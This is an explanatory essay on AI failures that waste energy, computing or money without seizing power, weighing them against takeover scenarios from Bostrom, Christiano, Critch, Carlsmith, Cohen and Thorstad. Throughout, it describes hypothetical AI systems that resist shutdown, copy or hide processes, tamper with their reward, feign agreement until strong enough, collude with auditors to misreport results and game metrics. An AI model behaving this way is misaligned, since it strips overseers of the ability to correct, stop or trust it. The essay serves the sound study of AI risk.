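# AI failures that drain resources without seizing power

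## What a resource-draining AI failure is

A resource-draining AI failure occurs when AI systems use large amounts of energy, computing power, money or human attention and give people little of value in return, without any system trying to take control from them. Most writing on AI catastrophe concerns systems that do take control. In a hypothetical resource-draining failure, a logistics company instructs an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) to forecast demand as accurately as possible, and gives it an account for renting computing power. Each extra simulation slightly reduces the forecasting error, so the agent keeps renting. Competitors install similar agents. Some years later, these agents consume a large share of the region's electricity. Hospitals and households pay far more for power, some factories close, and the forecasts are about as useful as they were in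 the first month. No agent has hidden anything or defied anyone. An employee at any of the companies could shut down that company's agent with one command, but none does, because each company can afford its own bill and none wants to forecast worse than its rivals.

### Three conditions and a test

A resource-draining AI failure meets three conditions. First, the AI activity uses enough resources that people outside the organisation running it feel the effects. Second, it produces little or nothing that people value. Third, the systems do not contest human control, meaning that they neither aim to harm people nor resist being stopped. A *resource drain* is any use of energy, computing power, money or attention by AI systems that meets the second condition. Many drains are too small to count as failures of this kind, and some don't count because the systems contest human control.

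Whether a system drains resources depends on how much people value its results, regardless of the system's own measure. In the logistics example, the measured error falls every month, but the companies get almost nothing from the improvement. High spending alone doesn't make a system a drain, since an expensive search for a vaccine may be the best use of the machines. A search that finds nothing isn't a drain either, if it was a reasonable choice when people made it.

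The everyday word "hostile" is too imprecise for the condition about control, because the standard accounts of AI takeover involve no malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), an early survey of ways humanity might end, describes a superintelligent system whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked, because of a programming mistake rather than ill will. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprints the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is a fair reply to stories about resentful robots, but it has much less force against a machine that takes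 matter because matter is useful for computation. If absence of malice were enough, Bostrom's system would count as non-hostile, and the category would include the takeover scenarios it is meant to exclude.

A better test is to see what happens when someone tries to end the activity. In a pure resource-draining failure, the system does not hide, copy itself to other machines, disable the off switch or otherwise resist, and switching it off would end the harm.

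Resistance matters because it is the defining feature of *power-seeking*, an AI system's effort to gain or keep control over resources or people, including against attempts to stop it. The forecasting agents are a borderline case. They acquire computing power, but they buy it with their owners' money and lose it when the owners close the account. The reason to expect worse from more capable systems is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and machines, and an agent that has been switched off can reach almost none, so an agent has reason both to acquire resources and to avoid shutdown. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases an argument about catastrophic power-seeking on this thesis.) Heavy consumption by itself is therefore equally consistent with harmless overuse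 and with the early stage of a takeover.

The test has weaknesses. It depends on what a system would do, and good behaviour so far is imperfect evidence of that. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that a system might find out what its programmers wanted only so that it could pretend to agree until it was too strong to shut down. Switching a system off may also fail to end the harm even if the system doesn't resist, because people may already have died or a hospital may depend on the system that is draining its budget. Such cases are much worse than a financial loss that stops when the system is switched off, but they still differ from a takeover, in which people lose the ability to decide at all.

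### How bad a drain could be

This report distinguishes three sizes of harm because people often mistake an argument for a small harm for an argument for a large one. *Ordinary waste* is money or electricity spent on output nobody wants, and whoever pays for it bears most of the loss. A *catastrophe for many people* is a drain on electricity, income or other necessities that ruins or kills large numbers of people, but from which humanity can recover. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

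The last definition follows Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed even a severe global recession or a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", though he added that endurable events can be horrible. The logistics example would also be endurable, even if it led to mass poverty, because the power stations and the people would still be there once the agents stopped.

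The condition about control therefore fits awkwardly with the largest size of harm, because a drain that people can halt is usually one they can recover from. To be existential, it must do permanent harm before it is halted, or continue because nobody halts it. Bostrom's survey contains two possible routes, though he tied neither to AI systems like today's. One is depletion. If a civilisation has used up its easily reached coal, oil and minerals, and a separate disaster then destroys its technology, the survivors may never recover. He thought outcomes of this type much less probable than sudden extinction. The other comes from an argument he cites about a race to colonise space, in which selection favours replicators that spend everything they have on sending out more replicators. Nobody rules in that future, and it produces almost nothing of value. Bostrom warned that such a race might be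 impossible to halt once begun. That could be true even if the replicators resisted nobody, because they could be out of reach.

### Bostrom's benign and malignant failures

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the ways an AI project can go wrong into benign and malignant failures. The guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, while in many other failures the AI does not do much. A malignant failure leaves no second try, and only a project that has built an extraordinarily competent agent can fail so badly. The guide compares this to a satellite navigator, which gives competent directions to the wrong place if the driver types the wrong address, but doesn't work at all if someone crosses the wires inside it. A large resource drain falls between a malignant failure and one where the AI does little. The systems work well enough to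 win budgets and keep running, but too badly for running them to serve any purpose, and they never need the overwhelming advantage that a malignant failure requires.

The malignant failure closest to a resource drain is *infrastructure profusion*, Bostrom's term for an AI that turns vast resources into equipment for a goal of little value. He argues that even a modest goal can have this effect. An agent whose only goal is that ten paperclips exist would make ten, count them, and still have some tiny probability ε of having miscounted. If the goal is worth 1 when met and 0 otherwise, stopping now has an expected value of 1 − ε. Building a bigger computer to check the count again lowers the chance of error to some smaller number ε′, which raises the expected value to 1 − ε′. The agent will therefore build the computer however slight the improvement, because its goal includes no penalty for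 doing so. A sensible reasoner never gets ε to exactly zero, so the agent never stops building.

The argument is vulnerable if the agent's goal includes a penalty for using resources. If each round of checking subtracts *c* in the same calculation, the agent stops as soon as another round would gain less than *c*. The reading-group guide mentions related remedies, including short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Another proposal is to let the agent rest once it is, say, 95% sure of success. Bostrom replied that the agent might not reach 95% by any route a person would expect. Danaher, in the IEET commentary, found it hard to know what to make of this, since outlandish possibilities may or may not become probable with an advanced AI. That doubt seems right. The paperclip argument shows that a goal with no penalty for using resources is dangerous in a very capable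 agent, but it doesn't show how often anyone would build such an agent.

### The Riemann hypothesis, imagined and proved

In another of Bostrom's examples of infrastructure profusion, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI rearranges the solar system into "computronium", matter organised for computing. The scenario is older than the book. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

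The Riemann hypothesis was proved without incident in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes a collaboration in which the mathematician chose the line of attack and Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The work presumably took a lot of computing power, but Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's it used.

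So the task did not need a solar system's resources, and people could give it to a powerful AI, get an answer and stop. This does not refute Bostrom's argument, which assumed an agent with one overriding goal and the strength to seize whatever served it, whereas Claude worked under what Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called judicious and patient prompting. Claude also had no need to keep doubting its result, because outside checkers could confirm it within a day.

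Several writers took the proof as a warning. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium, arguing that methods that master mathematics should also work for improving AI. Häggström also fears that systems this good at mathematics may soon be good enough at AI research to escape control. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the ability does not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. This disagreement is about how soon a takeover might become possible, and it has little bearing on failures that drain resources without seizing power.

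To understand drains, it is more useful to ask what the computing produced. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so much of what they hoped to gain from a proof was new mathematics. Williams reports that this proof is so long and rough that it is too early to say whether it contains any. Few people would call the effort wasted, and it is far from a drain. Still, if the value of the field's most celebrated result remains partly unclear for months, judging the value of a million routine AI outputs will not be easy.

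### Four cases

The conditions sort some familiar examples quickly and others less so.

The *paperclip maximizer*, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, easily meets the conditions about scale and value but fails the one about control. Being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, so in the usual telling it stops people from switching it off. That makes it a takeover, and making paperclips is only what the AI does with the control it gains. A paperclip factory that grew absurdly large but closed on request would be a drain.

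Bostrom's Riemann machine comes closer, because the consumption itself kills people, but it fails for the same reason. The solar system's inhabitants would never consent to its conversion, so the machine would have to override them or give up. This suggests that the more of the world a system consumes, the harder it is to do so without conflict.

Suppose a company lends an agent some servers for a software task, and the agent starts using them to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to run calculations that earn digital coins. The scale is trivial, and the value is doubtful, since the coins may enrich somebody but the calculations serve no purpose of the company's. Control is harder to judge, because the agent has put resources to a use nobody granted, which is already a step towards power-seeking. How to classify the failure depends on what happens once the company discovers it. If an engineer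 ends the process and it stays ended, the company has suffered a small drain. If the agent has hidden the process or moves it to another machine, it has begun to contest control, and the amount of electricity involved hardly matters.

The clearest example is a company's forgotten agents. A team might set up several dozen agents to watch competitors' prices and write weekly reports. When the project ends and the team disperses, the agents keep writing reports for months. They would stop if someone told them to, which would end the cost, but nobody remembers that they exist. For one company this is ordinary waste. It could become a larger problem only if many organisations did the same, or if the agents' output set other agents to work.

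None of the four cases meets every condition at the scale of a catastrophe. Two are large enough but contest control. The other two are too small, though they might leave control alone. The dispute is over whether any failure could be that large without contesting control.

### Four views

That dispute has no single literature or agreed name. Economists have modelled machines whose reproduction leaves people with less to consume, and competitors who use up a prize's value in trying to win it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have measured how consistently models pursue goals. Essayists have imagined economies in which companies run by machines trade mostly with one another. Together, this work suggests four views.

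On one view, a drain is a distinct kind of catastrophe, because automated economic loops could absorb what people live on without any system trying to rule them. On a second, people would try to stop any drain large enough to be catastrophic, and it would then either stop or turn out to be a takeover, so the category contains no catastrophes. On a third, drains are one part of *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. On a fourth, markets should correct the problem, because whoever pays for the computing will stop if they get nothing in return. A participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion made this argument about a machine that never finishes checking its work: "No one would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer."

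## The view that a drain is a catastrophe of its own kind

The case for treating a resource drain as its own kind of catastrophe comes mostly from essays and short stories about automated economies. They describe how companies could hand one job after another to machines, each time for good commercial reasons, until the machines work mainly for one another. Not all of the writers expect this outcome, and some reject it.

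### An economy without people

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. One eventual customer is a suburban mother who drives her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but people want the profit and the batteries for reasons of their own.

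Alexander then removes the people one at a time. A genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a business-running program replaces the chief executive. He calls these "good decisions, from a profitability perspective". Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm replaces the human owners. Finally the customers change, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. If the same thing happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies, which sell to other automated companies. Alexander describes the resulting economy as "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", although its statistics would show healthy growth, with new mines, railways and factories.

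Alexander imagines two companies in response to the objection that people still own the companies and buy the goods. One uses steel to produce mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product if that is cheap enough. They could keep trading with each other, "tiling the universe with steel and mining-robots", even if nobody else wanted either product.

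A simple calculation, which is not Alexander's, shows what would keep this loop going. Suppose a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and digs up enough ore for three tonnes of steel before it wears out. That is enough to replace it and build two more, so the number of robots triples with every generation, without any customers. But the loop also needs land, ore and electricity, which outsiders own at the start. The two companies have to sell those owners something they want, unless the owners are also automated businesses that will take robots as payment. A loop that serves nobody therefore has to be larger than Alexander's example, because it must contain nearly everything it needs.

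Alexander also argued that the first companies sold to people, later ones sold to companies that sold to people, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that gives them nothing. He concluded that such loops could form only by accident. Small accidents do happen, as when two bidding algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Errors could also build up along a supply chain. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the next one wants, the mine may end up doing something no person wants. But Alexander wrote, "I don't think the future will be like this," because he expected superintelligent AI to transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

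As long as the steel and robot companies only trade, the example meets all three conditions for a resource-draining failure once it is large enough. Later in the essay, the companies start to escape human control. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing service with no offices or executives, which pays strangers in Bitcoin to run its software. A government could destroy it only by arresting every driver and passenger. This service is hard to classify because it does not aim to survive, but its design makes it nearly impossible to switch off. His more intelligent companies are easier to classify. They would look for a loophole in a ban on paving over the Amazon, which is already a way of contesting control.

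### Getting what can be measured

Alexander's loops need an accident to start them. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how AI systems could reach a similar outcome without one, by doing what people reward them for.

The first part of his essay begins with a limit of trial and error. A program can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error can't teach it to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning therefore helps more with goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than with the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. Over time, pursuing the measurable goals stops serving the real ones. Police forces bring down complaints by suppressing them, and companies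 raise profits by manipulating customers. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers only convince them that they have. This last case is the closest to a resource drain, because the investors' wealth grows on paper but buys nothing they want.

For a while, people can repair the damage by choosing better measures. Christiano expects this to fail once the system is too complicated for human reasoning, because the repairs must then come from trial and error too. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and a country that puts on the brakes will fall behind its rivals. He calls this "going out with a whimper". (Later writers describe a similar process as gradual disempowerment.)

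This scenario is large enough to be a catastrophic drain, but it only partly meets the other two conditions. Christiano grants that people "really will be getting richer for a while", so much of the activity has value at first. Control weakens without any system planning it, as attempts at reform run into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers". Each of those systems might stop if its owner switched it off, but together they make reform fail. The second part of the essay is about systems that seek influence and ends in an ordinary takeover. Christiano adds that "there isn't a clean line" between the two kinds of failure.

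Christiano also expects the first stage to be short. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers thought it described a catastrophe without robot armies. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later, and that the first part of the post was misleading in that sense. He had focused on the earlier stage because it was the last point at which people could have acted. Shulman doubted that this stage could last, because people would either use AI that still behaved fairly well to undo the damage or, if they no longer could, go on to lose nearly everything.

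### Factories that supply factories

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), comes closer to Alexander's economy. It begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and warehouses, design robots and choose investments, and investors put in money for fear of missing out. When the designs become too complicated for people to assess, they judge them by profits, product popularity, and whether American cities stay safe in war games. In one of the crude early failures, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without matching revenue. People respond by auditing the auditors, adding sensors, and training the systems to avoid anything that will look suspicious later.

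By the middle of the story, the "automated factories are mostly making components for automated factories". New industrial centres supply construction that is "several degrees removed from any real human use or understanding". People "could shut the whole thing down", but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce forecasts showing this.

This is the nearest that either story comes to a catastrophic drain. The machinery is enormous and most people have no idea what it is for, though they could still shut it down. But people are getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and they feel society is improving. The disaster comes later, when the systems for detecting problems break down and the story becomes one of takeover, with machines destroying sensors, seizing data centres, and stopping or killing anyone who would intervene.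 Christiano didn't offer the story as his best guess. He assumed alignment was harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought it likely that events could go wrong much earlier and more messily, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere until civilisation collapsed. That version might not need a takeover, but it is hard to call widespread theft non-hostile.

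In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story with the same order of events. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that can run without outside supplies. At first they sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Later nobody can close their facilities, because they are "well-defended" and people depend on them for basic needs. Less and less of what the companies do then benefits anyone, and people eventually run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

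Critch's story helps explain how this could happen with nobody in charge. No company plans the outcome, and reforming one would achieve little because a competitor would take its place. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

In all three stories, people prosper while they can still stop the machines, and have lost control by the time the prosperity ends. This order makes sense because the benefits are a large part of why nobody stops the machines. A writer who ended the benefits early would have to explain why people kept the machines running, and anyone who believes in catastrophic drains has to explain the same thing. The best explanation in these stories is rivalry between states, since a government may keep running an industry that gives its citizens nothing if it believes that stopping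 first would mean defeat.

### Machines as customers

The stories also assume that an economy can keep going when ordinary people no longer buy most of what it makes. The first commenter on *Ascended Economy?* objected that nobody can replace the consumer, because there are billions of people. Even if most became economically obsolete, the commenter argued, a few million very rich ones would remain.

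*The Autofac Era*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong named after a Philip K. Dick story about self-replicating factories, develops this objection into a forecast. It predicts that AI will do almost all work within about five years but will have no wants of its own: "Tool AI would be just as happy to sit turned off". People would therefore remain the only source of demand, and states would pay everyone a basic income so that they could keep buying. When a commenter asked why this was more plausible than Alexander's version, the author replied that automating consumption removes the reason for doing anything, and that when parts of an economy became completely self-serving in the past, they collapsed and were called bubbles.

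The author then conceded that a whole economy might behave differently. A bubble usually bursts when investors try to turn their paper gains into something they want and can't find enough buyers. If every investor were a program that only reinvested, none would try to cash out. The author thought such an economy might sustain itself, but couldn't see how it would arise, because the smaller bubbles would collapse before they could merge. This is a serious problem for Alexander's accidental loops, which would have to develop in a world where most suppliers still wanted money they could spend.

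Other commenters argued that demand could come from elsewhere. One pointed out that if the rich keep all the money, the economy will produce palaces and rockets instead of cars and ordinary houses. That is a good reply to the claim that production must collapse, but it describes extreme inequality rather than a drain, because the owners value their palaces. Another suggested that powerful groups of people and AI systems would want to expand their control, and that the resulting arms race would provide all the demand an economy needs. Such an arms race might well be worthless to almost everyone, but a system that joins it to gain control is seeking power, so this reply raises the problem of takeover again.

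In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025) describes a future in which AI agents would earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on the energy, memory, network access and processing power they need for the work. Technology companies would then compete for trillions of AI customers instead of 9 billion human ones. Rushkoff attributes this vision to very wealthy technology owners and doubts that it will come true. Based on the current technology, he expects little more than "a fierce market correction".

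Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can behave this way. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents needed energy to keep operating and, without any economic instructions, began to produce things, exchange resources and negotiate over opportunities. But the researchers had built the need for energy into the environment. In Rushkoff's version, an agent's electricity is a cost of doing a job that some company must want done, so the customer would be the company, just as the customer for a delivery van's diesel is the business that runs the van.

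Economists can describe an economy in which this difference disappears. Anton Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines alike as entities that supply work and absorb resources in order to maintain or multiply themselves. Output *Y* depends on human work, machine work and a factor *T* that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. All of it goes either to people (*X*ʰ) or to machines (*X*ᵐ):

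*X*ʰ + *X*ᵐ = *Y*

The buyer in this equation need not be human, and Korinek concludes that a machine-only economy is possible. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explains in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from Darden, his business school, and the two serve the same economic function. This establishes that such an economy is coherent, but not that anyone would build one.

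A machine economy would not necessarily harm people either. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model of trade in which the most powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker agents in any equilibrium. Their uselessness is harmless if they take nothing from people. In Korinek's framework, very productive machines can even support a larger human population, and the danger comes from the scarcity of *T*. That scarcity weakens the hopeful part of Rushkoff's essay, in which people no longer needed in the machine economy go back to treating food and housing as common resources. They would still need land and energy, and Rushkoff accepts that there would be competition for energy.

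In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers what happens if the machines don't buy anything. On an imaginary island, 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but total demand is 200, so most of them stand idle. In a fuller numerical example, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 5% and output falls by nearly half, although the economy could produce far more than before. Imas thinks these conditions are too extreme to hold in practice, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would step in. Even so, the example shows that losing human buyers could cause mass poverty without any drain. The outcome depends on whether machines hold money and spend it on themselves,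 as they can in Korinek's framework but don't on Imas's island.

### Systems too lazy to take over

The machines in these stories are, if anything, too good at their jobs, but a computational physicist who is sceptical of AI extinction has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that deceitful, sycophantic and lazy AI is the more likely problem. The physicist imagines a researcher who wants to breed mice that are good at solving mazes. The researcher can time how long the cheese lasts but can't see inside the maze. Mice that squeeze through a gap in the wall get the best times, so the researcher ends up breeding mice that cheat, and blocking one gap only sends them to the next. AI companies are in a similar position because they favour systems whose work looks impressive and costs little.

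According to this argument, the same pressure makes conquest unlikely. Taking over the world is difficult and dangerous, and it takes a lot of effort to plan. A system that works towards being the best Go player in ten thousand years will lose out to one that wins today's games and flatters its owners. Lazy systems would be misaligned but would have little reason to cause extinction. They could still do enormous damage if people put them in charge of government departments and large parts of the economy, because the metrics might all improve even as everything got worse.

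This is a more convincing account of harm without takeover than of resource drains. If selection favours easy shortcuts, it works against systems that consume ever more electricity and computing power. The waste would instead be the money and effort people spend acting on bad work. The physicist also allows that a lazy system might hide some money and hire people to protect it from interference. The system would stop once people found it easier to tolerate than to destroy, but by then it would have resisted human control.

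### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the complete case for a separate category of catastrophe. Put together from their work, it has four premises.

1. Each time a company replaces people with machines, the change is profitable for that company. This is the least disputed premise, although companies that buy lazy systems will sometimes be wrong about the profit.
2. Automated companies can keep trading with no human buyer at the end of the chain. This is disputed. Korinek's framework permits it, while the bubble objection casts doubt on whether such trade could ever get started. Economists have also built formal models of self-copying machines, which Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, relates to the paperclip maximizer.
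3. No person or AI system is in charge of the whole, so the trade can continue without anyone seeking power and no single owner can end it. This is partly disputed. Few people think that anyone runs an entire economy, but a government can close an industry, and several governments can agree to do it together.
4. The trade can grow until it takes the energy, land or income that people live on, and would still stop if people tried to stop it. This is the most disputed premise. In Christiano's and Critch's stories, the machines do that much harm only after people have lost control of them.

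If all four premises are true, AI could cause a catastrophe without a takeover. The first three could be true of an economy that wastes a lot without ruining anyone, so the case for a separate category depends mainly on the fourth.

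## The view that large drains are takeovers or can be stopped

According to one simple argument, no drain could both ruin large numbers of people and stop on request. People will try to end any drain that takes what they live on. If the system responsible resists, the event is a takeover or a failed attempt at one. Otherwise, the harm ends.

### Damage that stays passive

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is mostly about systems that resist containment, but it also gives the main reason to think that people could contain a system that doesn't. Its argument has six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform people at important tasks; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder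 to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to use; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power over people and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

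Carlsmith mentions resource drains only where he explains why he concentrates on power-seeking. He compares power-seeking with ordinary accidents. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but it "remains passive". Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to get away from the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking system would, perhaps with more intelligence than they have. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't defend that power when people step in. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct" the problem before it became existential.

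This is a narrower claim than the simple argument needs. Carlsmith accepts that such systems may cause a lot of harm, and doubts only that the harm would reach an existential scale. A drain that impoverished a country for ten years and then ended would be consistent with what he wrote. The limit set by existing power is also weaker for a drain than for a plane crash. A crashed plane can't get more fuel, but an agent with a company account can get more computing power every month, without having to seek it, if its owners keep paying.

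In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions things that copy themselves as a closer analogy to power-seeking AI. His examples include pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined microscopic machines that turn everything into more of themselves), though he adds that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Such things complicate the simple argument. A computer virus has no plan to survive, yet cleaning one machine achieves little if the virus has already reached a thousand others. If copying itself to other machines counts as resistance, a program can contest human control without trying to.

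### How a useless aim becomes a struggle

The other half of the argument is that a very capable system with a useless aim probably would resist shutdown. The general reason is instrumental convergence, since even a pointless goal is hard to pursue after a shutdown. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops a more specific version for reinforcement learning, in which software receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring more of it.

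The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which two of the three researchers wrote for general readers, uses a magic box to illustrate the problem. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two explanations, that its reward matches the number on the box or that it matches the number in front of the camera. To find out which is right, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper. The agent then has no reason to improve the world, because it can earn the highest reward by writing a 1.

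The argument has six assumptions, and the agent reaches the piece of paper only if four of them hold. One is that the agent can think of explanations for its reward at least as well as a person can. But an agent could think of an explanation without acting on it, just as someone can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still decline it because taking it would change what they care about. This objection is weaker for an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another, since it can do well only by working out what earns points and then pursuing that.

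The agent must also run experiments when the information is worth what it gives up to get it, and it must not begin with a strong bias against the camera explanation. That bias depends on the agent's experience. For an agent that has only ever played chess, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one about computers and cameras, so it may never seriously consider the camera explanation. An agent that runs a business has to understand the physical world anyway, so the camera explanation adds little to what it already knows.

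The remaining assumption at this stage is that the agent gives up little by running the experiment. Holding up a piece of paper takes almost none of the time that matters to an agent that plans for decades, but it could use up much of that time for an agent that plans only a few seconds ahead. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of short-sightedness as a possible remedy, along with imitating people and avoiding risk, though they have concerns about each. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Marcus Hutter worked on both papers, and they are compatible because the danger applies to agents that meet the assumptions, and developers might be able to build agents that don't, though safe designs protect people only if developers use them.

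An agent that has reached this point is useless but still harmless. It looks at its piece of paper and uses about as much electricity as before. People can still unplug it, though they can no longer steer it.

The struggle starts when the agent acts to protect its future reward. Its camera might break, and The Conversation lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as things that could damage it. An engineer who comes to remove the paper also threatens the reward. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent has glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. So the agent has a reason to resist people well before it uses enough energy to affect them.

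As in Bostrom's example of the ten paperclips, the agent consumes enormous amounts because the remaining risk never reaches zero. It therefore keeps adding to what the University of Oxford quotes Cohen as calling an "ever-more-secure fortress". The more patient the agent is, the stronger this incentive. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 every day until something destroys the camera, and the daily risk is one in a million. The expected total is then a million. Halving the risk doubles the total to two million, which could justify a very large fortress. But if the agent values each day 10% less than the day before, its expected total is only about 10, and halving the risk increases it by less than one part in 200,000. Even a tiny penalty for using energy would stop that agent from building.

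The last two assumptions determine whether the agent succeeds. It must have some way to gain this much control, which an agent in a sealed room with a few permitted actions might not have. It must also be able to outcompete people for resources. If both hold, the researchers conclude, the agent will leave people no energy to grow food.

This example supports the simple argument, because the agent that uses up everyone's energy is also fighting them for it. But it describes only an agent that plans far ahead and steadily pursues one goal. Whether capable AI systems behave like that or drift between goals is an empirical question.

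### What a theorem about shutdown proves

Other researchers have tried to prove that resistance is normal for a much wider range of agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that they haven't proved enough. He separates three claims that people often confuse, from weakest to strongest: power would help with many different goals, many agents would pursue power, and many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third. Thorstad says that money helps with most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

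The best-known theorem in this area, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, concerns agents that can choose to be shut down. In a simplified version, the agent picks one of three final states and stays there: off, in one corner of a room, or in another corner. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent enters the room in the other four. If the room had 99 corners, being off would have the highest reward in only 1% of assignments. The full theorem covers agents that move around and collect rewards as they go. Roughly, if the possible futures after one action include a copy of all those after another, at least as many reward assignments favour the first action as the second. Shutdown leads to only one future, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

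In his most useful objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two corners, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the theorem's logic, most agents should then choose Dreamland. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If an intelligent agent would instead notice that all ten states are much the same and no better than being off, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do.

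Dreamland is unconvincing as a remedy. The agent is safe there because nothing in the model can reach it, but a real computer counting sheep would use somebody's electricity. The computer would itself be a resource drain, and switching it off would again cut its possible futures to one. Dreamland does work as an objection to counting states, though. Thorstad also points out that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

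He is less persuasive about what AI systems would want. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours for research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model understands the problem, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do after months of working on such a task.

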